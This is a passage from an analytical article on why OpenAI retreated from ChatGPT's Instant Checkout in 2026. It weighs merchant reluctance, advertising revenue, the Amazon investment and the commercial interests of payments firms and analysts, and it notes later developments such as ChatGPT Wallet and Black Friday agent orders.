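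Sending a product feed takes much less work than connecting a checkout. A retailer might have stayed out of Instant Checkout because its engineers were busy, then sent a feed because that was easy. The retailers' quick arrival in March therefore fits either explanation.

Several merchants did give up the checkout, which is the strongest reply to Cohen. Etsy and Walmart joined Instant Checkout, Gap agreed to sell in Gemini, and Shopify's president said his merchants were waiting for AI companies to let them in. Reluctance probably kept some large chains away, which would have made Instant Checkout less useful. But reluctance can't have been the main reason shoppers bought so little from the stores that joined.

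### Advertising and the Amazon partnership

Advertising was already a better source of income for OpenAI than Instant Checkout in early 2026, and it soon reached $100 million in annualized revenue. To match that with a 4% fee, Instant Checkout would have needed $2.5 billion in annual sales, which a few dozen Shopify stores could hardly provide.

That comparison gives OpenAI a motive, but it depends on Instant Checkout's poor sales, so it doesn't explain them. OpenAI could also have kept both businesses, as Facebook does with its "Buy now" ads. And OpenAI probably would not have built ChatGPT Wallet if it had lost interest in payments.

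The evidence for the Amazon explanation is mostly timing. On February 27, 2026, Amazon and OpenAI announced a partnership in which Amazon would invest $50 billion in OpenAI. News of the retreat from Instant Checkout came five days later. On March 11, Amazon said merchants could send it feeds of products it doesn't sell itself, so that its customers could find these products and buy them from the merchants.

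Forrester also thought an alliance with OpenAI could help Amazon win back shoppers. Amazon had once led as a starting point for product searches, but in Forrester's February survey, 71% of US adults online had used Google to look for products in the past month and 54% had used Amazon. ChatGPT came third. Forrester imagined Instant Checkout becoming an Amazon "Buy" button inside ChatGPT, though it presented this as one of several scenarios and acknowledged that it didn't know what would happen.

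Later events have not supported the idea. Forrester wrote that OpenAI's partnership with Shopify appeared to be over, but on March 24 Shopify connected its merchants to the relaunched ChatGPT. That day OpenAI named several of Amazon's competitors as data suppliers, but not Amazon. In November OpenAI built its wallet with card companies, while Amazon was still blocking AI agents from its store.

Walmart had also complained in January, before the investment, about single-item orders. The partnership may have made it easier for OpenAI to stop competing with Amazon over checkout, since large investors can influence such decisions privately. But weak sales were reason enough to stop, and no published evidence shows that Amazon asked OpenAI to.

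### Who calls it a delay

Many of the people who describe the retreat as a delay work in payments, an industry that has been spending heavily on AI. Jones, a payments consultant, said the retreat should not be seen as a failure of AI shopping, and Crone, another payments consultant, denied that OpenAI was retreating from payments at all. They know the technical problems well and may be right, but their clients would need less advice about AI payments if shoppers didn't want to use them.

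Stripe has an even more direct interest, because it developed the protocol with OpenAI and sells merchants tools for AI shopping. That makes its admission that AI shopping had been "overhyped too early in some corners" more convincing. Stripe wrote this in its annual letter on February 24, eight days before news of the retreat, according to Forrester. It placed the industry in the first or second of five stages but still predicted a huge effect if different companies' systems could work together.

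Companies that emphasize research over checkout have commercial interests too. Semrush sells tools that help brands appear in AI answers, and both of its surveys end by promoting them. Adobe sells analytics and AI products to retailers. Forrester advised merchants to keep their own checkouts and spend little on AI channels until these prove their value, but it also sells consulting sessions on the subject.

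The claim that the retreat is only a delay is also hard to disprove without a date or a sales figure. McPherson made a more specific prediction, that AI agents would soon be able to use websites designed for people, so AI companies wouldn't need to build their own connections to stores. ChatGPT Wallet now works largely this way. Forter found that only 20% of agents' orders in the week of Black Friday went through a commerce protocol, so most of the others presumably used ordinary checkout pages.

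McPherson also doubted that many people would let an agent pay until they had seen enough successful purchases. Agents placed few orders on Black Friday, which fits his view, but this could equally be because few people had access to an agent and many stores still blocked agents.
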